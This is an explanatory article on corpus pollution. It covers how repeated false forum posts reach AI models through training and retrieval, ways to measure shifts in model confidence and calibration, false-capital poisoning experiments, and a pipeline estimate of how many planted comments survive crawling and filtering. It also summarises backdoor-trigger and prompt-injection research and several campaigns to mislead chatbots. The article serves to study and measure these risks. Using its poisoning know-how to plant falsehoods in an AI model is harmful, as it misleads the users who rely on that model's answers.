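# Corpus pollution: how repeated false claims in online forums change AI models' answers and confidence

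## How forum posts reach an AI assistant

Corpus pollution is the spread of repeated false text across the sources that an AI model learns from or searches. Some of it is deliberate, and some is an old joke or an honest mistake that people copied. Forums, comment sections and wikis are especially exposed because almost anyone can write in them and AI companies want what people write there. Reddit, a site of user-run forums called subreddits, has content deals with OpenAI and Google. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes Reddit as one of the sources that chatbots cite most often. The worry is that a false claim repeated often enough in such places could lead an assistant to a wrong answer or make it more confident in one.

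Researchers have studied how false claims affect AI models by training open models (which anyone can download) on text with planted falsehoods, by putting false documents into prompts or simulated search results, and by running small demonstrations on the live web. No one appears to have published an experiment that involved flooding live forums with false claims and then measuring commercial models' confidence on benchmark questions (test questions with known correct answers).

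### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ on the list and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The software then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Whatever the model has learned about the world is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers used to compute the scores, rather than in a separate table of facts.

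Suppose the lighthouse at Carrow Point, an invented place, first shone in 1847, but a few dozen forum posts give the year as 1874. The false year is the injected answer. Before anyone wrote those posts, a model completing "The Carrow Point light first shone in" might have given 1847 a probability of 0.60 and 1874 a probability of 0.10, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other continuations. (If a year takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.) If something raises the score for 1874 by 2 and leaves the other scores alone, the probabilities become about 0.37 for 1847 and 0.45 for 1874. The wrong year is now the most likely answer, even though the score for the true year has not changed.

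Forum posts can change an AI model's answers and confidence through training, which changes the model's weights, or through retrieval, which adds the posts to the model's input.

### The training route

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. At each position in a passage, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training on a post that gives 1874 therefore pushes up the model's score for 1874. The push is proportional to $1 - p$, so repetitions have less effect as the model learns to predict 1874. Training on pages that give 1847 pushes the score for 1874 down.

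If 30 passages give 1874 and 10 give 1847, all after exactly the same words, the probabilities that minimise the total loss are 0.75 and 0.25, which match the dates' frequencies. But real text is never this uniform. The false date may appear mostly in chatty threads and the true one in a gazetteer, and a model can learn to predict each date in its own context. The number of posts therefore doesn't convert directly into a probability, and only an experiment can show which date an assistant gives when a user asks for it directly.

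Developers usually train a model further before releasing it to the public. Continual pretraining, the further training of an existing model on newly collected text, can add recent posts without developers having to build a new model. Instruction tuning, a later stage of training on example requests and replies, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It also affects which learned continuations appear in conversation, so a falsehood can be stored in the model's weights but rarely appear in its replies. Partly for this reason, DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, used a model without instruction tuning in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), its audit of propaganda in training data. The group gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would write out the rest.

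For the lighthouse posts, this route is slow and uncertain. A crawler has to collect them, they have to survive the developer's filters, and then the developer has to train and release a model. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, issues a new collection of roughly 2 billion items each month, but the wait after that is much longer. The model that DFRLab tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and came out in July 2024, so the newest posts it could have learned from were already about seven months old on the day of release. A place in the archive is no guarantee of a place in the model, either. DFRLab found thousands of pages from one Russian operation in Common Crawl from before that cutoff and could not get the model to reproduce any of that material. (That is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, since a model can pick up a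 claim without memorising anybody's wording.)

If the posts do get through, everyone who uses the model is exposed, however they phrase the question and whether or not the assistant searches the web. Everyone who uses another company's product built on the same weights is exposed too.

Deleting the posts afterwards does not help much, because developers often train on snapshots of websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but that a false edit on the page at the moment of the snapshot stays in the snapshot. DFRLab calls a full retrain the only fix once harmful text is in the weights. That is probably too strong for a single false date, because later training on accurate text could lower the score again. Still, an operator cannot remove the claim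 from the model by blocking a web address.

### The retrieval route

Retrieval changes the model's prompt, not its weights. When a user asks about the lighthouse, the assistant's software queries a search engine, fetches some documents and adds them to the prompt along with the question. The model computes its probabilities as before, but the text it is continuing now includes the forum thread. A thread that gives 1874 six times may well raise the probability of 1874, but only in that conversation. If another user's question brings up a different page, the model computes new probabilities with that page in the prompt.

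The delay between a false claim's publication and its appearance in chatbots' answers can be less than a day. In early 2026 a BBC technology journalist, later the guest in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, published a made-up article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes an account that leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Schneier's title is misleading, because the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web. No developer collects text, trains a model on it and releases the result in a day.

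How many people a post reaches by this route depends on how often searches return it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines assistants that run many searches and write a report with citations. Over 176 questions in 11 topic groups, pages that users had written or could edit made up 17–23% of the addresses that three open systems fetched, and 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research. Searches for differently worded questions on a topic also kept returning the same few pages. One thread can therefore reach many users, through several companies' products at once if they all search the same web. Carrow Point is likely to be a data void, a question on which little reliable text exists, so a thread about it would compete with few other pages for a place in the prompt.

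A retrieved falsehood lasts as long as the page stays up and search engines keep returning it, which can be a long time. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke. But the error is quick to fix once somebody notices it. In June 2026, Search Assist, the answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, a group of Reddit users made up the story, a supposed news site ran it as fact, and the AI answer repeated it. The database's summary says that DuckDuckGo described Search Assist as having been "deliberately tricked", and fixed the result. A security specialist quoted in Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), an article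 in a Brazilian business magazine, distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model produces a claim that none of its sources contain. Here the system summarised sources that did contain the claim, without properly assessing their reliability.

The same post can travel by both routes. When Google announced its deal with Reddit in February 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year (Fortune, 2024), it wrote in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that the data would help it to "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content. Reddit may now want to leave the deal, judging by a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Indian Express' *‘AI Overviews yet to make positive impact’*. Ending the deal would not necessarily close either route, since Google said in its 2024 announcement that its use of publicly crawlable pages was a separate matter. Each route can also add material to the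 other. If an assistant retrieves the false date, 1874, and a user pastes its answer into another forum, the next crawler finds one more page with that date.

### Problems that resemble corpus pollution

News coverage tends to put several different things under the name "AI poisoning", and evidence about one of them often says little about another.

A hidden-trigger attack, also called a backdoor, teaches a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, then do something the attacker chose. The best-known number in this field comes from research on such attacks. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights) produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. DFRLab cites the figure as a warning about propaganda, and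 Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, uses it to introduce poisoning in general. But the figure is no guide to the dose, meaning the number or share of false statements, that would change a model's answer to a factual question. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so nothing in the rest of the training data counteracts the attack, whereas posts about the lighthouse have to compete with every accurate page about it.

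Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in web pages and addressed to the assistant, such as to ignore the user or recommend a product. The lighthouse posts contain false evidence rather than instructions, and they would mislead a human reader too. Even with a defence that stops it from obeying any instruction in a retrieved document, an assistant can still read 1874 in six posts and give that as its answer.

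Benchmark contamination occurs when correct answers to test questions leak into the training data, often because people discuss or copy the test online. The model then scores better than its ability warrants. Corpus pollution supplies wrong answers instead, which would likely lower the score. A single thread about a test question may well contain the right answer and several wrong ones. The two effects can then partly cancel, so an unchanged score does not rule out either.

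### Who floods forums, and why

Marketers have the most obvious motive because they want chatbots to name their products. They call this work answer engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the practice of pushing pages up search rankings. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported in June that the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, blamed companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy for covert posting aimed at AI chatbots. The moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved discussion into weekly threads, though one of them worried about punishing sincere members, as Jacobs recounts in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*. The moderators' interpretation of activity in their own forum is good evidence that companies are trying to influence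 chatbots, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot's answers changed. Not all such promotion is false, and only false claims count as corpus pollution.

*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports Reddit's claim that its improved detection has caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. That figure does not show how many it missed. In the same article, Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, says that whether one calls the practice poisoning or a brand campaign depends on one's perspective.

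Some activists post on forums to make AI assistants give bad answers. They don't need anyone to believe a particular claim, and an absurd one serves them better because it makes the assistant look foolish. The subreddit r/PoisonAI, which reports link to the rabies story, dates from January 2026, and its founder told Exame that the only reason for it was hatred of generative AI. By mid-August it had 34,000 members according to Exame and 46,000 according to Gray. Other activists target training without using forums. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed crawlers computer code full of errors, with the stated wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". If it worked, this would make models worse at programming but would not favour any one false answer.

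State-linked networks try to spread particular claims. Russian organisations were paying people to write forum-style comments and edit Wikipedia long before chatbots mattered, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. The newer Pravda network is a large collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, and analysts disagree about how certain its purpose is. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this kind of activity wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots, whereas DFRLab's 2026 audit calls the intent almost certain. Pravda's pages are not forum posts, but they are cited on sites that the public writes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia,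 LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles in several languages, mostly to its earliest site. A reader, crawler or search assistant that reaches such an article finds the claim presented with a source.

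## Measuring a model's confidence in a wrong answer

If an assistant tells someone that the Carrow Point light first shone in 1874, the reply alone doesn't show that forum posts had anything to do with it. The model may have had the wrong date all along, or it may give 1874 once in every ten tries. To blame the posts, a tester has to measure the model before and after it meets them, and also find out what the same amount of accurate text would have done. The steps are:

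1. Choose questions that the model already answers correctly. It helps to ask each one several times and in several wordings, because one right answer may be a lucky guess.
2. Fix the injected answer to each question in advance (1874, for the lighthouse). Otherwise the tester can count any later mistake as an effect of the posts.
3. Record the model's confidence in the true answer and in the injected one.
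4. Expose the model to the false text, by training it further or by adding the text to its prompt.
5. Measure again, with the same questions, instructions and settings.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on a matched control: a copy of the model, or a prompt, given the same amount and form of text with the true claim in place of the false one.

The control is probably the most tempting step to skip, since the training route then requires a second training run. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, were unusually careful with it. They trained eight open models further on short sentences about countries and their capitals. One copy of each model trained on sentences that named a false capital, such as Berlin for France. Another copy trained on the same sentence patterns, in the same positions and order, but with the true capitals. In some of the experiments, they reassigned each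 capital to exactly one other country, so every city appeared equally often in both versions. If the counts had differed, a rise in the probability of "Berlin" might only mean that the training text contained the word more often.

Two training runs on identical text also produce slightly different models. For two of the models, Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second truthful copy with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The two truthful copies disagreed on some questions, and the researchers subtracted that disagreement from the difference between the truthful and false copies.

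A retrieval test needs only a second prompt, containing the same forum thread with 1847 in place of 1874. In either kind of test, though, text that repeats the truth can push a model towards it, so the difference from a truthful control combines the harm from the false text with the help from the true text. A third group exposed to neutral text can separate the two effects, and the same authors' experiment on bushfire misinformation included such a group.

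### Three ways to measure confidence

The token probabilities described earlier are the most direct measure of confidence. They come from the calculation that produces the answer, and they can change long before the answer does. They are also very sensitive to the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had already given to questions from four datasets and computed the probability of those answers after different prompts. The average probability per token was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A tester who changed the prompt between two measurements could therefore report a large rise in confidence even if the model had seen no false posts.

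Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. It can be measured for almost any question and any assistant, and users see it and respond to it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, let people revise their answers to reasoning questions after seeing a model's answer. People's overconfidence rose by 4.2 percentage points when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's stated confidence.

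The five models in that study were themselves overconfident by between 20% and 60%. They stated similar levels of confidence even though some were far more accurate than others. These models are old now (the best was OpenAI's o1), but the finding is still a useful warning that stated confidence may also change little after a flood of posts.

Newer models seem to state their confidence more reliably. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that stated confidence had become more robust than token probabilities when recent GPT models graded other systems' text. Warning the models that they had been overconfident and telling them to argue both sides first also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 8.0% to 4.1% for GPT-4o and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. Because grading differs from recalling a fact, these results don't establish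 how well stated confidence would reflect the effect of false posts.

A tester also has to record which answer the stated figure belongs to. If a model answers "1847, 90% sure" before exposure and "1874, 90% sure" afterwards, its stated confidence hasn't changed, but its answer has. Kim and Kang found that models' ratings of answers supplied to them barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, so asking the model to rate 1874 directly does not reliably solve this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

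Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measures confidence as the share of replies that match the most common one, so 6 matching replies out of 10 give a confidence of 0.6. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such measures are often better calibrated than the confidence a model states. For corpus pollution, the share of replies that give the injected answer is more useful, whether or not that answer is the most common.

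Measuring how often a model gives a rare answer takes many samples. If a model gives 1874 with a probability of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that 100 replies contain no 1874 ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A worse difficulty, noted in *Proxy Confidence* (2026), is that many deployed agents answer almost identically every time. A hundred identical replies may come from a model that is nearly certain or from one in which the wrong answer is only slightly less probable than the right one. For an assistant that searches the web, the count also includes variation in the pages it happens to fetch, which makes it a poor measure of what the model has learned, though a fair one of what users will experience.

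### What closed models reveal

Anyone can compute token probabilities for an open model. For a commercial model, testers can use only what the company's API returns, and access has become less reliable. In Hsiao's survey of APIs, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could return log probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, depending on the configuration. Google offered log probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, its Chinese-language documentation page on compatibility with OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on a model-auditing tool, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return log probabilities.

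Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI's *model guidance* lists GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, among the models whose reasoning users can't switch off, though they can switch it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the rule in the error message still holds, Astra returns no log probabilities. Reasoning would make them hard to interpret anyway, because a model has usually named its answer before it writes the final version, so the final token's probability may be close to 1 even if doubts appeared earlier.

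A short list of likely tokens is also of limited use, because if 1874 isn't among the five most likely continuations, the interface returns nothing for it, and a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand can go unnoticed. Some interfaces give log probabilities only for text the model has just generated, not for an answer the tester supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) works around this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by asking whether the context supports a proposed answer and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The paper describes this as a weaker test. For the lighthouse, it would measure how likely the model is to endorse 1874, which may differ from how likely it is to produce that date unprompted.

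Another workaround is to train a separate model to predict whether a commercial model's answers are right. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, built one from the responses of seven models. Given one right and one wrong answer from those models, it would score the right one higher about 86% of the time. The score could help a user decide whether to trust a reply, but it is the separate model's estimate of correctness, so a change in it does not necessarily mean that the commercial model's own confidence has changed.

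With most current commercial assistants, a tester can measure confidence by prompting the model to state it or by sampling answers to the same question repeatedly. It makes sense to do both, and to keep every prompt and setting fixed.

### Calibration and two ways to score it

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Many false posts could harm users by making a model wrong more often, but they would do more harm if the model stayed confident in the answers it now got wrong, because users would have no warning to check them.

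The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. For $N$ answers,

$$BS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Expected calibration error, or ECE, first sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, |\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)|.$$

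Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the model's average confidence in them.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which three are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin, so the ECE is 0.05. At confidence 0.9, each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 2.05, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

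False posts then change one of the model's confident right answers, the date of the lighthouse, into an equally confident wrong one. Accuracy in the confident bin falls to 0.6, the ECE rises to 0.15 and the Brier score to 0.285.

ECE can also improve when a model becomes less accurate. If the model had got four of its five 0.6 answers right, it would have been underconfident in that bin by 0.2. If false posts then made one of those four answers wrong without changing its confidence, the gap would fall to zero and ECE would improve, while the Brier score would correctly get worse. ECE also depends on where the tester sets the boundaries between bins, so it is safer to report ECE and the Brier score together, along with plain accuracy.

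Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families and releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Without a published baseline, a tester who wants to know whether forum posts have made one of these models more overconfident must first measure how overconfident it was before the posts.

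### Answer preference

The Brier score and ECE depend on the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. They don't register whether a particular falsehood is gaining on the truth while the truth still comes out on top. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with a formula that compares just two answers:

$$\text{answer preference} = \frac{\exp(F)}{\exp(T) + \exp(F)}$$

$F$ and $T$ are the mean log probabilities per token of the false and true answers. Averaging over tokens keeps a long name from scoring lower merely because it has more probabilities to multiply. The result depends only on the margin $F - T$. A margin of zero gives 50%, and the false answer ranks first when the margin is positive.

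In the lighthouse example, assume each year is a single token. The probabilities were 0.10 for 1874 and 0.60 for 1847, so the preference for 1874 was 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. After the score for 1874 rose by 2, that preference was about 55%.

The formula is most informative when the model's ranking of the answers stays the same. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 500 false statements about each of 11 countries. They did this three times with different false capitals, for 33 cases in all. In 15 of the 33, the model still ranked the true capital above the false one, so a right-or-wrong check would have passed them. But the mean margin for those 15 had moved from −18.4 to −0.15. The formula converts this to a rise in preference for the false capital from about one in 100 million to about 46%. In the 18 cases that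 failed, the mean margin moved slightly less, from −16.4 to +0.30, which converts to a final preference of about 57%.

These percentages come from converting an average margin, so they can differ from the average of the individual facts' preferences. For example, two facts with margins of −0.1 and −4 have a mean margin of −2.05, which converts to 11%, but their individual preferences are 48% and 2%, which average 25%. The 46% fairly describes how far the typical margin moved, but it isn't an exact average for the 15 facts.

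A preference of 46% also doesn't mean that the model has a 46% chance of giving the false answer. If 1847 had a probability of 0.0006 and 1874 had 0.0001, the preference for 1874 would still be 14%, though the model would almost never write either date at that point.

A model's written answers can also contradict the ranking. Tian and Rizoiu collected 17 replies in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, after training on false capitals, asserted one of them. In 10 of those replies, the true capital had the higher score on the same question. The opposite never happened in any of the three models they checked this way. One likely reason is that the score applies to an answer that begins with the city's name, while a model writing freely can name a different city at the end of a sentence. The wording of the request also mattered. The same Llama model asserted false capitals in 6 of 12 replies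 when asked for the city and in 11 of 12 when asked for a sentence. With only one training run per model, the exact counts don't mean much, but a good preference score clearly isn't enough to rule out false answers, so someone has to read the model's answers too.

### Guess the Capital

People often use a fact as one step in a longer task without asking for it directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital to test whether a false fact carries over to such tasks.

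The game has a board of eight city cards: a country's true capital, its injected capital and six others. Each card has a code of seven ones and zeros. The model answers seven true-or-false questions, one for each place in the code. Each question asks whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, the ones whose codes have a one in that place. A fixed program then picks the card whose code is closest to the seven answers, so the pick can change only if the answers change. Any two cards' codes differ in four places, so the program can correct a single wrong answer. The researchers read each answer by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false", and also asked about the four remaining cities so that a general leaning towards "true" would cancel out. No text about the game appeared in training.

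The table shows each model's average results over five runs after training with 1,000 added statements about each target country. In the last two columns, the figure before the arrow is for the truthful control and the figure after it is for false training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Injected answer on direct probes, false training (%) | Injected card picked in the game (%) | True card picked in the game (%) |
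|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

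On the direct probes, the eight models chose the injected capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, their picks of the injected card rose by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points over the controls. Someone who looked only at the direct probes would greatly overestimate how often the falsehood decided which card the models picked.

The game's error correction is one reason for the gap, but not the main one. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the injected one, and the injected card needs at least three of those four answers, or two and a favourable tie-break. On a single separating question, before any correction, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the injected side on 42.4% of boards, against 27–29% for truthful copies. This shift is real, but 42.4% is far below the 100% on direct probes. Those probes were openings of sentences much like those in the training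 text, so they may have measured how well the model had learned to complete such sentences more than its confidence in the false claim.

Counting only picks of the injected card also understates the damage, because answers that partly fit the true capital and partly fit the false one can lead the program to an unrelated third card. Google's Gemma-2-9B picked the injected card 10.3 points more often than its control, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points. Facts that a model still gets right when checked directly can also contribute to wrong picks. In the experiment with 500 statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B switched from the true card to the injected one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards involved countries whose true capital it still ranked first.

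None of these percentages estimates the effect that a flood of false forum posts could have. In the runs on the two smallest models at the 1,000-statement dose, false text made up about 35% of the tokens used in the further training, which included 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones about each country. Forum posts would be a tiny fraction of a commercial model's pretraining text. The game is evidence that a direct question can exaggerate or miss the practical effect of a falsehood.

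### Why a general benchmark can mislead

Developers usually track a model's knowledge with broad tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Tian and Rizoiu tested three versions of Qwen3.5-9B on its 14,042 questions. The original model scored 77.35%. A copy trained further on text naming Madrid as the capital of Spain scored 73.28%, and a copy trained on matching text naming Beijing scored 72.97%.

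The model's general-knowledge score fell 4.39 points after training on false text about Spain. The control, a copy trained on truthful text of the same kind, scored only 0.31 points higher than the falsely trained copy, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the further training itself, which can make a model forget other things or develop odd habits. The control, for example, chose option D for 40.6% of the questions, up from 24.2% for the original model.

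A missing control can also hide an effect. When the researchers put five worked examples before each question, the falsely trained model scored 72.08%, almost the same as the original model's 72.07%, but 1.16 points below the control, the truthful copy, which scored 73.24%. This time the difference from the control was larger than chance would easily explain.

The total MMLU score is also unlikely to reveal a single falsehood, because one question out of 14,042 is worth about 0.007 percentage points, far less than the ordinary variation between training runs. Often the benchmark has no suitable question. In a companion experiment, the researchers trained the same model on text that placed the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the model then favoured the false answer on all 12 targeted questions about the spleen's position. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen and only two of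 those ask where it is, both of which the model answered correctly. Its overall score was 0.21 points below the control's, which would not have alerted a developer who watched only the benchmark. A test for corpus pollution therefore needs its own questions about the targeted claim, in several formats, with the general benchmark kept as a check for wider damage.

One control run may not be enough either. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the Spain experiment with two more random seeds, training a truthful copy and a false copy each time. One pair nearly matched the original result, with the false copy 0.35 points behind. In the other pair, the truthful copy scored only 61.07%, for reasons unrelated to the truth of its training text, and the false copy scored more than ten points higher. A tester who had run only that pair could have wrongly concluded that training a model on the claim that Spain's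 capital is Beijing greatly improves its exam scores.

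## Estimating how many posts survive into training data

A comment that gives 1874 enters a model's training text only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a method for estimating how often comments on ordinary websites pass both steps. They simulated the comments and posted nothing on anyone else's site.

### The HalfLife estimate

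HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{extracted})$$

A page is injectable if a stranger can post a comment on it. The researchers searched for comment forms in the stored code of pages from 100 files of Common Crawl's December 2025 archive. About 373,000 of those pages had a comment system, but fewer than a quarter of these accepted comments without an account. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of all crawled pages are injectable.

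A saved page contains menus, adverts and code as well as writing, so developers use text extraction software that tries to keep only the writing. The researchers estimate the next probability, that a comment survives extraction, at 71.9%. To check the whole path, they posted test comments on their own private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. The example they show came through extraction intact. They also found over a million advertising slots in the crawl but no text adverts, because adverts usually load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

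Filtering removes far more, leaving only 5.5% of the pages that reach it. The researchers used Dolma 3, the openly released pipeline behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, which removes most web pages of any kind. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that language and heuristic filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, a loss of about 85%. The heuristics remove pages that are very short, very long, low in letters and digits, or full of repetition.

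These filters accept or reject a whole document, so whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the rest of the page. That would explain why repeated attempts to improve the comments with GPT-4.1 did not significantly raise their survival rate. The filters also don't check facts, and one simulated comment that passed claimed there is no gravity in Australia.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 crawled pages |
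|---|---|---|
| A stranger can post a comment | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment stays in the extracted text | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | about 1,340 |

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13% of crawled pages, slightly less than the 0.15% given in the introduction to the HalfLife paper. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in that month's archive, so 0.13% would be nearly 3 million pages.

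Wikipedia, the usual concern in earlier research on poisoned training data, supplies 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus, about half of HalfLife's percentage. The comparison is loose because HalfLife's percentage is based on crawled pages and Wikipedia's on documents. HalfLife's percentage also includes every page where a comment could have ended up, and no one would post on all of them.

At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 comments into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Most of those would fail at once because the page has no open comment form. Counting only pages that accept the comment, the number falls to about 6,300. The true number would be higher because spam filters and moderators also remove comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from a form in a page's code what protection the site has.

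The estimate mostly covers blogs. Pages built with phpBB and vBulletin, two common forum programs, made up fewer than 1% of the pages with comment systems, and only about one in twenty of those forum pages let people post without an account. HalfLife is therefore better evidence about comments under articles than about forum threads.

### Why 250 is the wrong threshold for a fact

The number 250 comes from the research on hidden triggers mentioned earlier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the pretraining text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the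 smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Graf and colleagues conclude that enough comments could get into training data to exceed known poisoning thresholds. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for hidden triggers, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a false fact.

A false date, unlike a trigger phrase, has to compete with accurate text. In the simplified case from earlier, where the model's probabilities match the dates' frequencies, suppose 250 passages give 1874 and $T$ passages give 1847. The probability of the false date is then

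$$\frac{250}{250 + T}.$$

If 250 passages repeat a false claim, they make up 83% of the passages on the subject when there are 50 true ones, and 2.4% when there are 10,000. A larger corpus tends to contain more true passages, so it takes more false ones to have the same effect. The central finding about triggers is that the number of passages required stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, but this depends on $T$, the number of true passages, being close to zero.

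Real text is messier than this formula, so the formula alone can't give the number of comments needed to change a model's answer. It does explain why 250 surviving comments might be enough for a question about the Carrow Point lighthouse but not for one about the capital of France.

A comment is also much shorter than one of those documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens. If comments averaged 50 tokens, 250 of them would contain about 3% as much planted text as 250 documents.

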